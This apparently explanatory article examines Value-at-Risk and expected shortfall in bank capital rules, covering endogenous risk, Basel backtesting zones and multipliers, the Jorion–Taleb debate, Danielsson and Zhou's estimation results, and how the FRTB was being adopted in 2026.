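Suppose a trading desk may hold positions with a VaR of up to $10 million. At a daily volatility of 1 per cent, that allows $430 million of shares. If volatility rises to 2 per cent and the bank updates its estimate, the desk must sell half of them. A single desk can do this without much effect on the market. If many banks have similar limits and estimate volatility from the same prices, they all have to sell at about the same time. Their selling pushes prices down and volatility up, which raises their VaR again.

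The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this *endogenous risk*, meaning risk that market participants create by reacting to one another. Sea walls don't face this problem, because the sea does not get rougher when engineers revise their estimates. A bank that calculates its own VaR assumes that market risk is likewise unaffected by how participants react to it.

In a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Risk*, Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, examined whether capital charges for market risk had destabilised markets, particularly in 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. He argued that capital requirements should be reasonably smooth over time, which most writers on VaR had ignored because they focused on accurate one-day forecasts. He also cited evidence that volatility can hardly be predicted more than ten days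 ahead.

A VaR that follows volatility closely has fewer unexpected exceedances but forces banks to sell in a crisis. A smoother VaR avoids the forced sales but is too low when volatility jumps, which is when the bank most needs it to be right.

### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are the bank regulators of the main financial centres, writes standards that each country then turns into law. Under the backtesting chapter of its *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own model compares its one-day 99 per cent VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an *exception*.

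The bank makes the comparison twice, once with its actual results and once with what it would have earned if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Trading during the day affects only the actual results, so the second comparison is a cleaner test of the model. The higher exception count decides the bank's zone, which is green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

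If the days are independent and losses pass VaR with probability q, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a green result is

P(green) = Σ C(250, j) qʲ (1 − q)^(250 − j), summed over j = 0 to 4,

where C(250, j) is the number of ways to choose j days out of 250. Take a model that claims to cover 99 per cent of days but really covers 98 per cent, so that q is 0.02. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 per cent, and they add up to 43.9 per cent. A bank whose losses pass VaR twice as often as they should therefore has a 44 per cent chance of a clean result. The next table extends the calculation, using figures from the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*.

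| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (as claimed) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee says it has an amber zone because no single cut-off would clear most accurate models and also catch most inaccurate ones. Repeating the test helps catch inaccurate models. The 98 per cent model has only a 4 per cent chance of staying in the green zone for four years in a row, but an accurate model has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it at least once in that time.

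For a normal distribution, a model with 98 per cent coverage understates VaR by about 12 per cent, and one with 97 per cent coverage understates it by about 19 per cent. The backtest is therefore poor at detecting errors of the size that sampling produces, but good at detecting a lasting jump in volatility. If volatility doubles for the whole year, the bank should expect about 31 exceptions and is practically certain to end up in the red zone, though by then it has already suffered the losses.

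The zone determines the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, which is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five exceptions and 2 in the red zone. The Committee's guidance bases the increase to 1.7 on a normal distribution. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98 per cent coverage, and the 99th percentile of a normal distribution is about 1.14 times the 98th. With a tail exponent of 3, the ratio would be 1.26 and the multiplier would have to be about 1.9. The Committee acknowledges that fat tails may call for larger increases. Even the red-zone multiplier would not make up for doubled volatility on its own, because it is only a third higher than the green-zone multiplier.

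The binomial calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, which is least true in a crisis. A sudden market change can produce many exceptions, and under the guidance, supervisors may treat such a case differently in "the most extraordinary circumstances". Otherwise, ten exceptions lead to an automatic increase.

The test counts exceptions without regard to their size, although under the guidance supervisors should worry more about losses far beyond VaR. A trade that loses money on 0.9 per cent of days would on its own leave a bank in the green zone 92 per cent of the time, however large the losses.

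A bank that reports too low a VaR has more exceptions on average, which lowers its chance of a green result. An exact calculation shows that reporting a VaR 5 per cent too low cuts that chance from 89 per cent to about 80 per cent when the tail exponent is 4, a typical value. Danielsson and Zhou argue that the test also rewards banks for understating their risk, because they calculate that a bank could report a VaR at least 5 per cent too low and keep the 89 per cent chance. Their 5 per cent comes from an approximation that works badly for a count of only five large losses.

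A modified version of their argument still holds, because fatter tails do give a bank more room to understate its risk. A bank willing to accept that 80 per cent chance could understate its VaR by about 5 per cent with a tail exponent of 4, and by about 10 per cent with an exponent of 2. Both amounts are small compared with the errors that a change in volatility causes.

### Jorion against Taleb

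VaR spread through banks in the 1990s after J.P. Morgan published its method. In *Risk2*, Jorion (1996) showed how to calculate and reduce the estimation error in VaR, and called VaR "an indispensable tool to control financial risks" despite that error. Taleb, then an option trader, attacked VaR in an interview with *Derivatives Strategy*, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). He compared it to a defective altimeter, which is more dangerous to a pilot than no altimeter. Jorion defended VaR in the same magazine, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997).

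By Taleb's account, he and Jorion agreed on many points, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

Jorion argued that daily volatility can be measured much more precisely than average daily returns. This is correct if volatility is constant. With 250 days of normally distributed data, the typical error in the estimated volatility is about 4.5 per cent of its value. For a share with an average return of 0.03 per cent a day and a volatility of 1 per cent, the typical error in the estimated average return is 0.06 percentage points, twice the average itself. Taleb replied that volatility is too unstable for the argument to hold, and said he would accept VaR if volatility were easy to forecast. In the first table, Jorion's argument corresponds to the row with 1.07 per cent and Taleb's to the row with 12.2 per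 cent.

Taleb also argued that events had repeatedly refuted VaR between 1985 and 1995, since markets had moved by between 7 and 30 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss of more than seven standard deviations should occur about once in 780 billion days. Such moves are strong evidence against the normal curve but weaker evidence against a 99 per cent VaR. A seven-deviation loss counts as a single exception, and a bank that has one such loss and two smaller exceptions in a year has about as many exceptions as expected. The moves matter to a bank that uses VaR to judge how bad its worst day could be, but VaR is unsuitable for that purpose.

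Taleb's other objections concern how people use VaR. He expected bankers to use it as an alibi, to persuade shareholders and taxpayers that they had been careful when they had taken large risks they did not understand. He answered the defence that VaR "generally works" with the story of a trader who made 8 million in eight years and lost 80 million in eight minutes. Some defenders had claimed that VaR would have prevented the losses of Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994. Taleb replied that the county's problem was borrowing, which anyone could have found by simple arithmetic, without estimating volatility. An investor who has borrowed nine-tenths of the money loses all of their own if prices fall by 10 per cent.

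Taleb wanted risk managers to replace VaR with a list of what they would lose at particular prices, without attaching probabilities. This is a form of stress testing, which he and Douady dismissed along with VaR in a 2012 paper. They claim in the abstract that their method outperforms VaR, but the paper does not compare the two on any portfolio.

The best argument for VaR is that anyone can check it against 250 daily results a year, which is not possible with a list of scenarios. Danielsson and Zhou would keep statistical forecasts but not treat any single one as the truth, however carefully chosen. They would rather have risk managers treat VaR as one noisy signal among several, publish its margin of error, and refuse to calculate it when there are too few data. Their position is close to Jorion's, but they have less confidence in the VaR figure.

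### Expected shortfall

Daily 99 per cent VaR had been the standard for capital requirements since 1996, according to *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016), but after the financial crisis that began in 2007 it seemed to capture tail risk poorly and to be easy to manipulate. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing it with 97.5 per cent *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases.

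Expected shortfall would have revealed the risk in the trade that loses $20 million with a probability of 4 per cent. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes consist of that loss and, for the remaining 1 per cent, small gains, so the 95 per cent expected shortfall is $15.8 million, whereas VaR showed no loss. Two independent trades of this kind have a combined expected shortfall of $19.7 million, well below the $31.6 million for the two added together. Expected shortfall is coherent, and because it includes losses beyond the quantile, a trader cannot hide a loss by placing it just past that point.

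For ordinary portfolios, the change makes less difference than it might seem. Under a normal distribution, the 97.5 per cent expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99 per cent VaR is 2.33. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the two are essentially the same. If the tail follows a power law with exponent α, their ratio is

α/(α − 1) × 2.5^(−1/α).

The ratio of expected shortfall at 97.5% to Value-at-Risk at 99% is 1.06 for a tail exponent of 4, 1.11 for 3 and 1.26 for 2. The two measures are therefore close for most shares, whose average exponent was 3.31 in Danielsson and Zhou's data, but the gap widens as the tail gets fatter.

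They also compared how accurately a bank can estimate the two measures. For large samples, the variance of the estimated 97.5 per cent expected shortfall, relative to its true value, is 4(α − 1)/(5(α − 2)) times that of the 99 per cent VaR, where α is the tail exponent. The two are equally accurate when α is 6. The ratio is about 1.4 when α is 3.31, and it grows without limit as α falls towards 2, because expected shortfall averages the worst losses and so depends heavily on the very largest, which a short record may or may not contain.

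With both measures at the 99 per cent level, an exponent of 2.5 and 300 days of data, estimates of expected shortfall ranged from 0.42 to 3.42 times the true value. In the real share data, expected shortfall was less accurate than VaR with 1,000 or 5,000 days, but slightly more accurate with 300. That exception may come from the method, since resampling a short record cannot produce a loss larger than the worst one in it.

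Whether expected shortfall helps when the tail itself is in doubt depends on the kind of doubt:

- If a bank's volatility is equally likely to be 20 per cent lower or higher than estimated, allowing for this raises both measures by about 7 per cent.
- If the bank assumes a normal curve when losses follow a Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same volatility, it understates VaR by 11 per cent and expected shortfall by 20 per cent.
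- If volatility doubles, both measures are half of what they should be.

An average of past losses also leaves out any loss that is not in the record. A trade that fails on one day in 200 has a 29 per cent chance of not failing once in 250 days. Historical simulation from a record with no failures would give it the same expected shortfall as a harmless trade. Expected shortfall accounts for losses beyond the quantile only if the model already includes them.

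Danielsson and Zhou propose measuring risk nearer the centre of the distribution, where data are plentiful, and scaling it up. They estimate the 90 per cent expected shortfall and multiply it by 1.5 to get the 99 per cent VaR. With a tail exponent of 2.5 and 300 days of data, this narrows the range of estimates from 0.61–2.46 to 0.63–1.65 times the true value, although the estimates are 7 per cent too low on average. The correct factor depends on the tail exponent (1.5 for an exponent of 2.5, and 1.27 for 5), so the method is more precise only because it assumes an exponent that a bank can't check with 300 days of data.

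### The trouble with testing it

A supervisor can test VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it, but testing expected shortfall requires comparing a forecast average with the average of a few rare losses. In a year of 250 trading days, only about six fall in the worst 2.5 per cent.

Comparing forecasts of expected shortfall is also difficult for a theoretical reason. Statisticians can compare two forecasts of an average by their squared errors, because the true average gets the best score over many cases. A similar scoring rule exists for a quantile but not for expected shortfall on its own, so statisticians say that expected shortfall is not *elicitable*.

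The Basel standard therefore uses expected shortfall to set capital and VaR to test the model. The bank-wide test, described above, uses VaR at 99 per cent. Each trading desk must also pass its own test, and it loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99 per cent or more than 30 at 97.5 per cent in a year. These limits are generous. According to the Committee's table, a desk whose 99 per cent VaR covers only 95 per cent of days stays within the limit of 12 about 52 per cent of the time. If the desk's results are normally distributed, its VaR is 29 per cent too low, and the desk would rarely exceed the limit of 30. A separate test compares the profits and losses the model would have predicted from market movements with those from the bank's own pricing systems, and may find faults that counting exceptions misses.

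The rules still use VaR for the risk that borrowers default, at the 99.9 per cent level over one year, which is a loss a bank should exceed on average once in 1,000 years. The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* states that robust direct validation of such a model by standard backtesting "will not be possible", and relies on stress tests and other indirect checks.

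### Capital from the worst year

Losing more than one day's VaR does not bankrupt a bank, because the capital requirement contains a large margin, just as shaking beyond the design level did not wreck the Japanese reactors. A rough estimate of the margin uses the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $1 million, assumes the shortest period in the rules, ten days, and leaves out the other charges. The portfolio's 97.5 per cent expected shortfall over ten days is $7.4 million, and the multiplier of 1.5 raises the requirement to $11.1 million. The bank loses more than this in about 1 ten-day period in 4,400 if volatility stays the same, and in about 1 in 25 if volatility doubles.

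The standard protects against changing volatility mainly by making a bank base its expected shortfall on the most severe 12 months for its current portfolio, in a record that goes back at least to 2007. If volatility in that year was twice today's, the requirement doubles to about $22 million, and if those conditions return, the chance of a loss exceeding it is still 1 in 4,400. This provision gives more protection than the switch from VaR to expected shortfall, and regulators could have applied it to VaR as well.

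A bank that prepares for the worst year on record, with a multiplier of 1.5 on top, has a margin against a somewhat worse year, but it cannot tell from the record how much worse a future year could be. The Dutch found the same weakness in their flood defences in 1953.

Other parts of the standard limit how far a bank can rely on its own estimates:

- The bank must assume that it needs longer to escape from some positions than from others. The periods range from ten days for the prices of large companies' shares to 120 days for the volatility of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.
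- Half of the modelled requirement ignores any offsetting between broad classes of risk, such as interest rates and shares. If five independent classes each have an expected shortfall of $10 million, a normal model that allows for diversification gives $22 million in total. Simple addition gives $50 million, and the rule uses the average, $36 million.
- Where a type of risk has too few real prices to model, the bank must use a stress scenario. If it can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss.

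Each of these rules replaces an estimate that a bank could get wrong with a cautious assumption that applies to every bank. They are cruder than a good model, but they do not become less cautious after a few quiet years.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

The trading rules are known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), and the main financial centres have adopted them at different speeds.

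In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators withdrew a contested 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents derivatives dealers, calculated that the new version cuts the capital impact of using a bank's own models by 59 per cent (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The proposal set no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without one, risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start preparing. Until a final rule takes effect, American banks remain under the older rules based on VaR.

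In response to the American changes, the European Commission planned in May 2026 to begin work later that year on permanent changes to its own version of the rules, so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has planned to follow the Basel expected-shortfall model and approve its use desk by desk. Respondents to its consultation generally supported this approach.

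Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported in September that the Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already work under the new rules, had chosen the *standardised approach* but hoped that their regulators would follow the softer American rules. Under this approach, the regulator's formula, rather than the bank's own model, sets the capital, so the choice between VaR and expected shortfall has little effect on the amount. A common formula removes the incentive to pick a flattering model, but an error in it affects every bank that uses it at once.
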